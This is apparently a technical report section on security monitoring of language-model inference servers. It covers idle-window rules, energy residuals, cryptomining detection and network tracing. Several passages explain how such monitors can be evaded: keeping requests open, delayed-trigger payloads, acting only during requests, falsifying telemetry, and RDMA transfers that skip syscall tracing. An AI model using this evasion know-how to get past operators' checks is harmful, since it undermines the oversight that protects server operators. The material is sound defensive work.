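Both systems analyse a model that handles one request at a time. A busy server combines requests into batches and runs them through the model together. If a system call occurs during a pass that serves thirty requests, the monitor may be able to narrow the cause to those thirty but no further.

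Computing is even harder to divide among requests. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy GPUs use during inference. Each pass uses some energy that all requests in the batch share, mostly for reading the model's weights, and some for each request separately. For one seven-billion-parameter model, the shared energy ranged from 11 to 90 per cent of the total, depending on the workload.

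One method uses the scheduler's log, which records the requests in each pass. It assigns each request the energy used for that request alone, plus an equal share of the common energy of every pass that included it. Splitting energy by token count can give very different results. In one batch of eight, a request with a long prompt and a short answer was assigned 356 joules by token count but 127 by this method.

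However, the fair share is a rule for dividing a total among requests, and doesn't show how much computing each request caused. When Luo and colleagues ran the same 32 requests in a batch of 256 instead of a batch of 32, the requests' shares fell to between 29 and 86 per cent of their previous values. A monitor is more reliable if it compares the batch's total computing with all the requests in it.

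Streaming makes the end of a request unclear, because a slow client may still be receiving the answer after the model has finished. A client may also disconnect while the model is still generating, so the gateway records the end before the server stops. An open request may not always be using the accelerator. For example, vLLM can put a running request back in the queue to make room for others and later process its prompt again.

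Thread reuse is an older problem. *Retrofitting Applications with Provenance-Based Security Monitoring* (2016) describes how operating-system traces of a web server can't be used to tell one client's request from another's, so each response seems to depend on every earlier request. According to *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a process with *m* inputs and *n* outputs has up to *m* × *n* possible links between them. A process with 50 incoming requests and 20 outgoing connections would give an investigator 1,000 possible pairs.

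Researchers have tried to reduce this number by tracking data as it moves through a program, but the survey reports that this can slow the program by a factor of two to ten or more. An approach with less overhead divides the program's execution into units, ideally one for each request. This is less effective on a model server that uses batching, because a single forward pass processes many requests at once.

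Asynchronous jobs that a server starts during a request can continue after the request has closed. For example, the server might complete its answer while it is still writing a log, moving cached data or running a slow tool call. The monitor can still attribute this work to the request if the server passes the request's identifier along with the job. Otherwise, the work appears to have no cause once the request has closed.

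Copying labels from parent to child processes doesn't solve every such case. One TensorAbuse attack plants a false Python library. The program that later imports the library isn't a descendant of the inference call, so it inherits no label. The monitor would have to label the library file as well.

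## Checking for activity when no request is open

The simplest live check needs only a count of open requests and a clock. Once a server has had no open request for a few seconds, it should be computing little and contacting only addresses the operator already knows about, so heavier computation or traffic to any other address needs an explanation.

The idea is about two decades old. In 2005, Cui, Katz and Tan, in *BINDER*, proposed detecting break-ins on personal computers by looking for outgoing connections that no keystroke or mouse click had triggered. For each connection, their system looks at three delays:

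- the time since the process last received user input or data
- the time between the last input or data that its parent process received before starting it and the connection
- the time since the process last contacted the same host

The limits are seconds for the first two delays and minutes for the last. A connection counts as normal if at least one delay is under its limit, if the connection is whitelisted, or if it matches an earlier false alarm. In a later paper, Cui sorts outbound connections into those the user intended, harmless ones the user did not intend, and malicious ones.

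In preliminary tests, the system produced no more than about one false alarm a week and detected real email worms and spyware. Cui and colleagues designed it for personal computers and explicitly excluded servers, which have no user at the keyboard. On a model server, an incoming request can take the place of the keystroke.

### The rule step by step

Let *R*(*t*) be the number of open requests at time *t*, preferably from the gateway's records. The operator chooses a grace period *g*, a baseline *b* for computing, a duration *d*, and a background list of addresses that the server may contact when idle. The monitor then works as follows:

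1. If the server is loading a model, the monitor uses the expected actions for loading and skips the remaining steps. Without this step, every download of weights would raise an alarm.
2. When *R* falls to zero, the monitor starts a timer. If a request arrives before the timer reaches *g*, the monitor cancels it.
3. When the timer reaches *g*, an idle window opens. It closes when the next request arrives.
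4. Within the window, the monitor flags computing that stays above *b* for the duration *d*.
5. Within the window, the monitor also flags any connection to an address that is not on the background list, and does so immediately.

The monitor applies no minimum duration to connections because a single short one is enough to send out a password. Short bursts of computing are common and mostly harmless, so the monitor flags computing only when it lasts longer. Suppose the operator sets *b* so that 1% of one-second readings on a healthy idle server exceed it. If the server is idle for 13 hours a day, flagging every such reading would raise about 470 alarms a day. Requiring three high readings in a row would reduce this to about one alarm every three weeks if high readings occurred independently. Real spikes tend to cluster, so the actual rate would be higher.

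The operator can find the baseline by leaving a healthy server without requests for about a day and recording its activity. Accelerator use is a better measure than CPU use, because vLLM's polling can keep CPU cores busy on an idle server. In *vLLM Tensor Parallel and 100% CPU usage when idle* (2025), a user with six GPUs reports that the number of fully busy CPU cores rose with the number of GPUs sharing the model.

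The operator therefore has to measure the baseline again after changing the hardware, the driver, the server version or a relevant setting. Otherwise, an upgrade that stops the polling would leave the threshold several cores too high, and a mining program could use those cores without crossing it.

### A worked timeline

In this invented example, the grace period is two seconds, the baseline is 5% GPU use and the monitor flags computing after three seconds. GPU readings arrive once a second. The server runs a health probe after ten seconds without activity, and the probe doesn't pass through the gateway.

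| Time (s) | Event | Open requests | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Request A arrives | 1 | Closes any idle window |
| 3.0 | Request B arrives | 2 | None |
| 4.0 | Request A ends | 1 | None |
| 7.0 | Request B ends | 0 | Starts the grace period |
| 9.0 | No event | 0 | Opens an idle window |
| 9.6 | The server uploads its log of both requests | 0 | Finds the address on the background list and records the connection |
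| 17.0 | A health probe uses the GPU for 0.1 seconds | 0 | Records one reading of about 10%, too short to flag |
| 20.0 | GPU use jumps to 90% | 0 | Starts timing the burst |
| 23.0 | GPU use is still 90% | 0 | Flags the burst |
| 26.0 | GPU use returns to its idle level | 0 | Records the end of the burst |

The log upload comes 0.6 seconds after the grace period ends, so the monitor would have raised a false alarm if the operator had left the upload's destination address off the background list. Lengthening the grace period to three seconds would also prevent the alarm, but the monitor would then ignore every connection in that extra second, whatever its destination. Adding the address to the list exempts only connections to that address.

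If the monitor treated each health probe as a request, the probe would close the window and start a new grace period. An otherwise idle server would then go unwatched about a fifth of the time.

The burst is easy to miss. If a third request had arrived at 21.5 seconds and taken four seconds to answer, the window would have closed after only 1.5 seconds of unexplained computing, and the next would have opened at 27.5 seconds, after the burst had ended. If the burst had come with a connection to an unlisted address at 20.3 seconds, the monitor would have flagged it immediately.

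### The smallest usable grace period

A short grace period leaves more time for checking, but if it's too short, the monitor will flag the end of ordinary requests as unexplained activity. The minimum depends on three quantities: the longest time *c* that clean-up normally takes after a request ends, the largest difference *e* between the gateway's and host's clocks, and the interval *p* over which the monitor averages each reading.

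By the host's clock, the last clean-up work can happen as late as *c* + *e* after the end time in the gateway log. The reading that includes this work may have a timestamp up to *p* later still. To avoid a false alarm, the operator needs

*g* ≥ *c* + *e* + *p*

With half a second of clean-up, clocks that agree to within 0.2 seconds, and one-second readings, the minimum grace period is 1.7 seconds, so two seconds would be enough. The sampling interval is the largest part of this, and many monitoring systems sample less often. For example, Splunk's *Kubernetes Anomalous Outbound Network Activity from Process*, a detection rule for traffic from containers, uses ten-second readings, which would raise the same server's minimum to 10.7 seconds.

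If the monitor records each connection attempt as it happens, for example with eBPF, there is no averaging interval, so a grace period of 0.7 seconds would be enough for connections. An operator can reasonably use a separate, longer grace period for computing.

Some clean-up takes much longer than half a second. If a client disconnects while the server is fetching a file for the request, the server may continue fetching it. Red Hat lists vLLM's default time limits for these fetches as 5 seconds for images, 10 for audio and 30 for video. A grace period long enough to cover an abandoned video fetch would leave little idle time to check on many servers. A better approach would be to pass the request's identifier along with the fetch, as with other asynchronous jobs.

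Clock error can also cause false flags when a request arrives, and a grace period doesn't prevent these. If the gateway's clock is 0.2 seconds ahead of the host's, the server can appear to open a connection just before the request that caused it. The monitor should therefore hold each flag until it has the gateway's records for the next moment or two, and drop the flag if a request began within the clock error of the flagged activity. This short hold works only if the gateway logs each request when it arrives. If the gateway logs requests only when they end, the monitor would have to hold its flags for as long as the longest request.

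### How much time the rule covers

The rule works only during idle windows, so its value depends on how much of the day they cover. The estimate below is the author's calculation from a simple traffic model, not a measurement from a live server.

Suppose requests arrive independently at an average rate of *r* per second (a Poisson process) and stay open for *S* seconds on average. Suppose also that the server starts each request immediately, however many are already open. A moment falls within an idle window if no request was open *g* seconds earlier and none has arrived since.

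The number of open requests at a random moment then follows a Poisson distribution with mean *rS*, so the probability of finding none is exp(−*rS*). The probability that no request arrives in the next *g* seconds is exp(−*rg*). Later arrivals don't depend on earlier ones, so the two probabilities multiply:

idle share = exp(−*r*(*S* + *g*))

Only the average duration matters, not how durations vary around it. With *S* = 4 seconds and *g* = 2 seconds, the formula gives these results:

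| Requests per second | Share of time in idle windows | Total per day | Average window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94% | 22.6 hours | 100 seconds |
| 0.1 | 55% | 13.2 hours | 10 seconds |
| 0.5 | 5% | 72 minutes | 2 seconds |
| 1 | 0.25% | 3.6 minutes | 1 second |
| 2 | 0.0006% | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |

Coverage falls to half at about one request every nine seconds. At two requests a second, a low rate for a public service, there is on average one idle window a day, lasting half a second. The rule therefore suits quiet servers, such as an internal tool or a model that a small team hosts for itself. It can check a busy server so rarely that a week without alarms is almost no evidence that nothing is wrong.

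The check on computing can raise an alarm less of the time than the table suggests, because a window must first have been open for *d* seconds. With *d* = 3 seconds and 0.1 requests a second, it could raise one only 41% of the time. If sampling every ten seconds lengthens the grace period to 10.7 seconds, the idle share at that request rate would fall from 55% to 23%. With the 30-second grace period for abandoned video fetches, it would be about 3%.

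Long requests also make idle windows rare. If a server that runs agents keeps each request open for a minute and receives 0.1 requests a second, it would be in an idle window only 0.2% of the time.

People tend to send requests in clusters, which leaves longer gaps than the formula predicts. For example, a server that gets two requests a second for twelve hours and none overnight averages one a second. The formula would put its coverage at 0.25%, but the true figure is about 50%. Nearly all of that coverage is at night, so the rule would still miss an intruder who works during office hours. On a server that queues requests, each request stays open longer as traffic grows, so coverage drops faster than in the table.

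Spreading the traffic over more copies of a model can leave each copy idle more often. If twenty independent copies share two requests a second, each copy gets 0.1 requests a second and is in an idle window 55% of the time. This doesn't work for mixture-of-experts deployments whose copies run dummy passes for one another, so the operator has to use the total request rate for those.

In practice, it's better to measure coverage than to rely on the formula. The monitor can record how long its idle windows last each day. A sudden drop without a rise in traffic deserves attention, because an attacker may be holding requests open to keep *R* above zero, or the count may be wrong. For instance, a routine in vLLM's source code publishes request counts only when they change. If a monitor that relied on these updates missed the one that returned the count to zero, it would open no more idle windows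 and raise no alarms until a later update corrected the count. The operator could easily mistake the lack of alarms for a sign that nothing was wrong.

### Baselines that ignore requests

Most off-the-shelf rules for detecting unusual traffic don't use a request log. They compare a program's recent behaviour with its past behaviour.

The Splunk rule for outbound traffic covers bytes, packets and, for TCP, new connections. For each process in a container, it compares every ten-second reading from the past hour with the average over the previous 30 days. A reading is anomalous if it is more than three standard deviations above that average, and the rule alerts only if it finds more than five anomalies in the hour. By default it runs once an hour on data between 10 and 70 minutes old.

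It's unclear how well this rule works. Splunk labels it experimental, leaves it switched off by default and has not fully tested it. The published query also appears to mistakenly use the average instead of the standard deviation for UDP, one of the two main ways of sending data over a network. As a result, UDP traffic has to exceed four times its average before the query counts it as anomalous, even if it normally varies little.

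The main difference is that the idle-window rule can catch transfers too slow to exceed the historical threshold. Suppose a model server sends 200 kilobytes a second on average, with a standard deviation of 150, which puts the historical threshold at 650 kilobytes a second. An intruder who copies files at 400 kilobytes a second in the middle of the night would stay below that threshold and could take about 1.4 gigabytes in an hour. The idle-window rule would flag the intruder's first connection to an unlisted address.

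If the intruder instead sends two megabytes a second in the middle of a busy day, while requests are open, the idle-window rule misses it and the historical comparison probably catches it. But the historical comparison would also flag a harmless jump in the number of users, which the idle-window rule would ignore. An operator whose server gets moderate traffic should probably run both checks.

Rules that compare inbound traffic with its past levels suit model servers less well. Moore, writing for Splunk in 2024, applied the same comparison of one hour with 30 days to the data that containers receive, to detect malware uploads and attempts to overload a service. Most inbound data on a model server is requests, so such a rule would mainly detect increases in user demand.

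Splunk's *Kubernetes Anomalous Inbound to Outbound Network IO Ratio* is the closest of these rules to a request-based check. A process that answers requests receives data and sends data back, so extra outbound traffic with no matching input changes the ratio. But the ratio also changes when users switch from asking short questions to summarising long documents. This rule and a similar Splunk rule for raw volume, *Kubernetes Anomalous Inbound Outbound Network IO*, respond only to anomalies that last more than an hour, so they are unlikely to detect an attacker who needs a few seconds to send out a key.

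Elastic's *Unusual Linux Network Activity* looks for unusual programs rather than unusual amounts of traffic. Every 15 minutes, it searches the previous 45 minutes for network activity by Linux processes that rarely use the network. It might well catch the shell that the false Qwen2 model started, since shells on a model server seldom open connections. It would probably miss hostile code inside the serving process, which uses the network constantly.

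### Regular connections and delayed triggers

Malware often contacts its controller at regular intervals to ask for instructions, a pattern security analysts call beaconing. Regularity is weak evidence of an attack, because the usage reports of vLLM and Text Generation Inference are just as regular. Elastic's guide for analysts lists a consistent rhythm, such as that of monthly or quarterly jobs, as a possible sign of harmless maintenance. The operator therefore also has to check where the traffic is going.

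If the background list is complete, the idle-window rule catches beacons quickly on a quiet server. For example, a program might contact an unlisted address every 15 minutes, regardless of requests. At 0.1 requests a second, each connection has a 55% chance of falling within an idle window, and the chance that five in a row all fall outside one is under 2%, so the monitor will probably raise an alarm within about an hour. The average wait for an alarm rises to around four days at one request a second and more than four years at two.

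Cui and colleagues' early system for personal computers has a loophole that a model server's monitor shouldn't copy. It treats a connection as normal if the same process contacted the same host within the last few minutes, which allows for web pages that refresh themselves. Malware could therefore get one connection through just after a user's click, then continue indefinitely by repeating it often enough.

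Hostile code with a delayed trigger waits before it acts, which makes it good at evading scanners, because they have to finish with each model in reasonable time. Ali and Case's scanner takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model and stops after at most 300 seconds, and they acknowledge that a payload on a delayed timer may not run in that time. Digregorio and colleagues' tool records only while the framework is loading or running a model, so it would miss a payload whose timer went off between calls. They knew of no model files in the wild that use tricks to evade dynamic analysis, though a payload that never runs during a scan would be hard to find.

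A monitor that runs for as long as the server does has a better chance of catching a delayed payload. If the delay doesn't depend on requests, the payload is as likely as any beacon to act in an idle window. The operator can improve the odds by leaving a newly loaded model without requests for a day on an isolated machine. Nearly all of that day is idle, so any timer shorter than a day will go off while no request is open. An attacker can still choose a longer delay or make the payload wait for the thousandth request.

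### Activity that occurs only during requests

Hostile code that acts only while a request is open never triggers the rule. All four TensorAbuse attacks start during a request, as do the forged fetches on the LMDeploy server and the uploads that a tool-using agent attempts mid-task. This timing need not be a deliberate attempt to evade detection, because the code runs when the model does.

An attacker can also deliberately send traffic while a request is open. Cui and colleagues recognised that malware could watch for user input and time its traffic to match. Their main defence was to match connections to input separately for each process, since malware running as its own background process receives no user input. This assumes that malware can't run inside a program that does receive input. On a model server, the assumption fails in the most obvious case, because code from a malicious model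 artefact runs inside the serving process, which receives the requests.

Another approach is to predict which connections a request should cause and investigate any others. Xiong, Malhotra and colleagues (2009) did this for web browsing by analysing the content of web pages. Similarly, when a request to a model server contains an image address, a monitor can predict a connection to that address and no other. Predicting the connections of an agent that chooses its own web searches is much harder.

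Idle windows can still provide indirect evidence about these connections. Suppose a server is in an idle window 55% of the time and has made ten well-spaced connections to some address, all of them outside the windows. If the connections were unrelated to requests, the probability of this would be about 0.03%, so they almost certainly depend on requests. A legitimate search tool would produce the same pattern, so this isn't a reason to raise an alarm, but the operator can look for the cause among the requests that were open at those times.

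Unexpected computing is harder to identify this way because the accelerator is supposed to be busy during a request. At 0.1 requests a second, open requests and grace periods together take up 45% of the day. A mining program that ran only during those periods could use the accelerator for almost eleven hours a day without breaking the timing rule. To detect it, the operator must estimate how much computing the requests should have taken.

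## Measuring computing that requests do not explain

Residual computing is the computing a server did minus the computing its logged requests should have needed. Both numbers are less exact than they look.

### What the meters count

CPU time is the simplest measure. Linux keeps a running total for each process, so a monitor that reads the total once a minute still captures all the CPU time used between readings. However, the total counts vLLM's constant polling as work. It is also a poor measure of GPU activity, because the GPU can run at full power while the process that started the job waits. CPU time is mainly useful for finding foreign programs that run on the CPU.

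For accelerators, most tools show a percentage labelled "GPU utilisation". NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the share of the last sample period in which one or more kernels (GPU programs) were running. The sample period is between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product.

This figure measures how long the GPU is busy, not how much arithmetic it does. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, has more than a hundred computing units called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). A kernel that keeps one SM busy for the whole period produces the same 100% reading as a kernel that uses all of them. A mining program that runs alongside inference could therefore add nothing to the reading. In the NVIDIA forum thread *GPU utilization*, a user reports readings that swing between about 0% and 100% for small and large models alike.

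Collection systems often read the figure less frequently than the GPU updates it. *DCGM Metrics*, from the cluster setup toolkit Omnia, gives a default interval of ten seconds. If each reading covers a second or less, the readings cover at most 10% of the time. That is enough for an hourly average, since 360 independent readings of either 0% or 100% would give an average accurate to within a few percentage points. But the monitor would miss most bursts of a second or two.

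NVIDIA's data-centre tools also offer finer measurements. NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics* defines SM activity as the share of clock cycles in which an SM has at least one warp, or group of threads, assigned to it. A warp that is waiting for data still counts. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* also describes tensor activity, which measures use of the circuits that multiply matrices, and memory activity, which in practice peaks at about 80%. NVIDIA's tools report these metrics once a second by default and can report them as often as every 100 milliseconds. Each value is an average over the interval, so a short burst of computing raises it slightly but may not stand out.

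*Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes how the finer metrics can mislead too. SM activity is a share of clock cycles, and an idle GPU lowers its clock speed. If a GPU is fully busy for half a minute at 1,900 megahertz and idle for half a minute at 345, most of the minute's cycles fall in the busy half, so the average could be about 85% instead of 50%. The paper's correction, which adjusts for clock speed and leaves out idle time, cut the average difference with NVIDIA's detailed profiler from 28 percentage points to about 2.

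They also found that the nvidia-smi command reports these metrics one interval late. With readings 90 seconds apart, a data transfer showed up 90 seconds late, so a monitor that didn't allow for the delay would compare the transfer with the wrong requests. A program that calls NVIDIA's software interface directly can choose when each measurement starts and ends.

A reading of GPU memory in use covers a single moment, and on a model server it hardly changes. vLLM reserves most of the memory when it starts, whether or not requests arrive. This makes a separate program easy to spot if it needs several gigabytes of its own, but hostile code inside the serving process could use memory that the server has already reserved.

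Energy is probably the best single measure for this purpose. Recent NVIDIA GPUs keep a running total of the energy they have used, so the interval between readings doesn't matter much. Wassermann and colleagues tracked 208 H100s for four weeks and compared average power with several activity metrics. Power had a correlation of 0.79 with the usual utilisation figure and 0.95 with SM activity, so the two metrics accounted for about 62% and 90% of the variation in power, respectively. These GPUs belonged to a university computing cluster, so the correlations could differ on a server that only runs inference.

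These device-wide meters don't identify the program responsible. NVIDIA's tools also report utilisation for each process, normally once a second, but a reply in *Questions on per-process GPU utilization* warns that this figure isn't accurate. The list of processes using the GPU is more useful than their percentages, because any unfamiliar name needs explaining, however little of the GPU it appears to use. But code that runs inside the serving process appears under the server's name.

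An intruder who controls the host can also falsify the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) considers whether computing effort and memory behaviour could reveal GPU use when the hardware's own reports can't be trusted. A simpler safeguard for many operators would be a power meter outside the machine. Its readings are much less precise because they include the power used by fans and other components, but software on the host can't easily alter them.

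### Predicting use from the request log

Suppose the server processes *P* prompt tokens and generates *D* output tokens in a period of *T* seconds. A simple prediction of its GPU energy is

predicted energy = *uT* + *aP* + *bD*

where *u* is the power the GPU draws when idle, *a* is the extra energy for each prompt token and *b* is the extra energy for each output token. Residual computing, measured here in joules, is the energy that the GPU used minus this prediction.

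The prompt and output tokens need separate terms because only the output tokens usually take a pass each. The three constants depend on the model, the hardware and the settings, so the operator has to measure them:

1. Load a trusted artefact on an isolated server. If a mining program is already running, its energy use will become part of the baseline.
2. Find *u* from a day without requests, as for the idle baseline.
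3. Send long prompts that ask for one-token answers to find *a*, then short prompts with long answers to find *b*. Use about as many simultaneous requests as the live server gets.
4. Run ordinary traffic for a week or two, and calculate the residual for each hour. The spread of these residuals gives the error band.
5. Repeat the measurements whenever the idle baseline needs measuring again, and after any change of model.

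The fourth step matters most because artificial requests are more uniform than real ones. *AI System Observability*, guidance from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, likewise recommends measuring baselines for resource use over a sufficient period of normal operation.

### One hour with a hidden load

In this invented example, a server with one GPU answers 1,000 requests in an hour. The requests average 2,000 prompt tokens and 400 output tokens each.

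| Item | Calculation | Energy (kilojoules) |
|---|---|---|
| Idle power | 100 watts × 3,600 seconds | 360 |
| Prompts | 2,000,000 tokens × 0.03 joules | 60 |
| Outputs | 400,000 tokens × 1.5 joules | 600 |
| Predicted total | | 1,020 |
| Measured total | | 1,210 |
| Residual | | 190 |

During calibration, the hourly residuals had a standard deviation of 5% of the prediction, or 51 kilojoules. The monitor flags any residual above three standard deviations, or 153 kilojoules, so it flags this hour. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a clean server would raise a false alarm about once a month.

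The cause was a mining program that ran for 12 minutes and added 250 watts. It used 180 kilojoules, and the other 10 kilojoules of the excess were ordinary prediction error. A fixed power limit would probably have missed the program, because the GPU averaged 336 watts over the hour instead of the predicted 283, and both are normal for a chip that can draw 700.

Detection also depended somewhat on luck. A 12-minute load of this size would cross the threshold in only about 70% of hours, because a negative prediction error can offset part of it. A 17-minute load would cross it in about 98%. If the program ran for five minutes every hour, the chance of an alarm in any given hour would drop to 6%, which still means one about every 16 hours instead of once a month. At two minutes an hour, alarms would come about every five days, and the program would use the GPU for 48 minutes a day.

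Adding up the residuals over a whole day helps if the hourly errors are independent. The daily threshold would then be 750 kilojoules, and the five-minute program would exceed it with 1,800 kilojoules. But some errors persist from hour to hour. If users switch to a kind of request that uses 3% more energy than predicted, the residual grows by about 730 kilojoules a day even without an intruder.

Energy is also a limited measure when a GPU is already at its power limit, because extra work can't raise the total much and slows the requests down instead. The operator should therefore also watch the time taken per output token. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 91 people who work with machine learning, provides anecdotal support for this. One participant reported a very large increase in response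 time when a language model shared a server with inference that was already running.

### Why the error band is wide

A 5% error is optimistic for many servers. The token formula assumes that a token always takes about the same amount of computing, but modern serving software makes that untrue in several ways.

Batching is likely to be the largest problem. The requests in a batch share the energy for reading the weights, so each token takes less energy in a larger batch. Suppose this shared part accounts for 1.2 of the 1.5 joules per output token in the example. If the same 1,000 requests arrive in clusters and the average batch size doubles, the shared part falls to 0.6 joules per token, and the outputs need 360 kilojoules instead of 600. The 240 kilojoules saved exceed the 180 that the mining program uses, so the residual would be negative and the hour would look unusually efficient.

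The operator can correct for much of this by adding the number of forward passes to the formula, with a fixed amount of energy for each. The scheduler has this number, but a compromised server could report extra passes to explain the energy used by mining. The gateway can limit this deception by counting the output tokens, since a server without speculative decoding needs few passes beyond those for the prompts and one for each output token.

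Caching reduces the energy used to process prompts, because the server can skip most of the work for an opening that is already in the KV cache. In the example, this would save at most 60 kilojoules. But if each of the 1,000 requests began with the same 50,000-token document, processing it every time would take about 1,500 kilojoules at the same rate, while processing it once would take about 1.5 kilojoules. A prediction based on the logged prompt length could be wrong by more than the original total, so the formula should count only tokens that the server actually processed.

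With speculative decoding, a method that needs less computing proposes several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass. The number of correct guesses depends on the text. An answer of 400 tokens takes 100 passes if each yields four tokens, and 200 if each yields two. In both cases, the log contains 400 output tokens and none of the rejected guesses.

Output length varies, but the log has the exact length once the request ends. Later tokens take more energy to generate because the model has to read a longer KV cache for each one, so a single answer of 8,000 tokens can take more energy than twenty answers of 400. A long answer may also start in one hour and end in the next. Running token totals prevent some of its tokens from being counted in the wrong hour, as happens when the log has only one entry per request.

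If these effects raised the standard deviation from 5% to 20%, the loads that fit inside the band would also quadruple. The mining program could then run for 20 minutes in every hour with the same 6% chance of an alarm per hour.

Comparing GPUs with each other avoids much of this uncertainty. When several GPUs share one model by splitting each layer between them, they all do nearly the same work for every request. An unusual batch or a long answer raises the load on all of them, while a mining program running on one GPU raises the load only there. The operator has to allow for small permanent differences between the chips, and a program that spreads its work evenly across the GPUs would escape this check. The check is still worth doing because it needs no token counts.

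For the same reason, the operator of a large deployment shouldn't rely on the total alone. A band of 15% around the total use of 100 busy GPUs is wide enough to hide 15 GPUs running full time.

### Mining, costly inputs and faults

A high energy reading can come from work unrelated to the requests, such as cryptocurrency mining, from requests that take a lot of computing to answer, or from a fault. These causes need different responses, and they can't be told apart from total energy alone.

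| Measurement | Mining or other foreign work | Costly inputs | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual computing | High | Usually small, since the tokens are in the log | Often high |
| Activity after requests stop | May continue | Stops when the answers are complete | May continue |
| Link to particular users | None | Often a few accounts | Usually none |
| Same requests on a clean server | Normal cost | Same high cost | Same high cost only if the clean server has the same fault |
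| Other copies of the server | Normal unless also compromised | High only if they receive such requests | Often high on every copy with the same version |

Requests that use a lot of computing are the easiest to identify because they leave a record. Elastic's detection rule *Potential Abuse of Resources by High Token Count and Large Response Sizes* flags users who consistently send many requests with high token counts and receive large responses. It runs every ten minutes on the previous hour's data. The rule can't establish intent because, as the monitoring company Coralogix points out, an abusive prompt of 100,000 tokens looks the same as a legitimate one.

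Some inputs take more computing than others with the same number of tokens, for instance because they cause many wrong guesses in speculative decoding. Such inputs produce a residual, and the best way to test for them is to replay the requests on a clean server. OWASP's *Input threats* lists execution time, model version and errors among the details that operators may log for each request. An operator who logs these can replay only the requests that were slowest for their length. If a request originally ran in a batch, replaying it alone isn't a fair comparison, so the operator should replay the surrounding requests too.

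The type of arithmetic a GPU performs can help detect mining. Many mining programs spend most of their time on integer operations, whereas language models rely on matrix multiplication. On H100s and newer NVIDIA GPUs, the interface that Wassermann and colleagues used reports the mix of integer, floating-point and tensor instructions. Low tensor activity alone is weak evidence of mining, because generating tokens for a small batch consists mostly of reading memory. If an intruder runs a different language model, the instruction mix may look entirely normal. The process list, the missing tokens and any connection to an unknown address are then better clues. ROME's developers first learned of their problem from such a connection.

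Faults often start at the same time as a software update. A resource leak grows steadily until someone restarts the server, while a polling loop keeps CPU cores busy but has little effect on GPU power. Participants in the survey by Naveed and colleagues mentioned resource leaks, faulty updates and misconfigured cloud infrastructure, all of which can occur without an attacker.

No one seems to have recently published an error rate for detecting mining on GPUs that serve models, but an operator can measure one locally. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Emulating Cryptomining Attacks* describes a harmless stand-in for mining that computes hashes, the main operation in most mining, so organisations can test their defences. Running it at several intensities during ordinary traffic would show how large a load the monitor misses. If the monitor flags all of 50 test hours at one intensity, the true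 miss rate at that intensity is probably below 6%. The result wouldn't cover an attacker who adapts the load to stay below the monitor's threshold.

### What the OWASP standard and current practice cover

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has an AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) for checking AI systems. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements at three levels, and most production systems should aim for at least the second. Chapter 12 covers monitoring.

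A March 2026 copy of the working draft, *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*, covers monitoring in chapter 13 instead. Its second-level requirement 13.4.3 is to monitor GPU and CPU utilisation, memory consumption and storage, and to send alerts when a threshold is crossed. OWASP warns that identifiers can change between versions, so an auditor shouldn't cite 13.4.3 as part of version 1.0.

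Other requirements in the draft cover token use per user and unusual ratios of output tokens to input tokens. An operator who met all of them would already have most of the data needed to calculate residual computing. But the draft's resource requirement covers only thresholds, and the mining program in the example would not trigger most of them. An alarm at 90% utilisation, for example, is not useful on a server that regularly reaches 100%.

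Operators currently monitor computing mostly to keep services fast. In the survey, 77% of participants monitored their live systems, and they commonly tracked CPU, GPU and memory use. Their responses to problems with these figures included adding machines, spreading the load and making the software more efficient. For security, they listed different data, such as access logs and breach reports. The earlier literature review by Naveed and colleagues also groups infrastructure with operations, one of the main areas people monitor, along with data, model behaviour and responsible use.

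The survey isn't representative of large AI companies. Two-thirds of the participants worked in teams of ten or fewer, and most were recruited through direct messages or a paid survey site. Still, the separation between performance and security data is a practical problem for detecting mining. If high GPU use automatically starts another server, a mining program that slows the first one down may only increase the operator's bill. About 40% of participants said that finding and fixing a problem takes them three days or more, and the program could keep running all that time.

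## Network connections and expected addresses

A network connection is easier to judge than a computing load because it has an exact destination, which a monitor can look up in a list of expected addresses. The hard parts are keeping the list short and knowing what each entry permits.

### What a monitor can observe

Before connecting to a named host such as huggingface.co, a program usually asks a resolver, a server that translates names into numeric IP addresses, for the host's address. This lookup is one of the few points at which a monitor can read the name.

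Programs cache the results of name lookups for a while, so a connection may not have a lookup just before it. Code that already has a numeric address doesn't need a lookup. According to Ali and Case, the command in the false Qwen2 model contained the attacker's IP address, so a monitor that watched only lookups would have missed the reverse shell. If all of a server's legitimate outside destinations have names, a connection to an outside address that no recent lookup returned is worth investigating.

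A connection attempt shows the destination's IP address and port, but not its name. The connect call passes only a pointer to the place in memory where the address is stored. ModelShield can't follow the pointer after the call, so it copies the address inside the kernel while the call is in progress. Failed attempts are worth recording too, since hostile code behind a good firewall may leave no other network trace.

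A program can send data over UDP without calling connect, because it can name the destination in the call that sends the data. One of ModelShield's patterns for credential theft has a sending step but no connecting step, so a monitor that watched only connect calls would miss this kind of theft.

The number of bytes sent helps distinguish a status message from a stolen file. A send call returns the number of bytes the kernel accepted, so ModelShield waits for the call to return before it records the event. Programs can also send data with the write call, which Ali and Case list among the file operations. To add up traffic correctly, a monitor has to check whether each write went to a file or a socket.

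A flow record summarises one exchange between two addresses, listing the ports, protocol, start and end times, and packet and byte counts. Routers and cloud networks can produce these records outside the server, where an intruder on the server can't erase them. But a flow record doesn't identify the process involved, and some devices write it only when the connection ends, which may be too late for a live check.

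It's best to collect both system calls and flow records, because the system calls identify the process and the flow records show whether the tracer missed anything. A flow with no matching system call means either that someone has tampered with the tracer or that the data took a route the tracer doesn't cover.

One such route is remote direct memory access (RDMA), which many large deployments use to move data between accelerator machines. The program makes system calls to set up the network card and register an area of memory. After that, the card can send the contents of that memory to another machine without a system call for each transfer. The only network calls that ModelShield traces are socket operations, so a monitor with the same list could miss the transfer of an entire KV cache or the weights. At 400 gigabits per second, 40 gigabytes of weights would take less than a second to transfer.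 To see this traffic, the operator has to read the byte counters on the network card or the switch.

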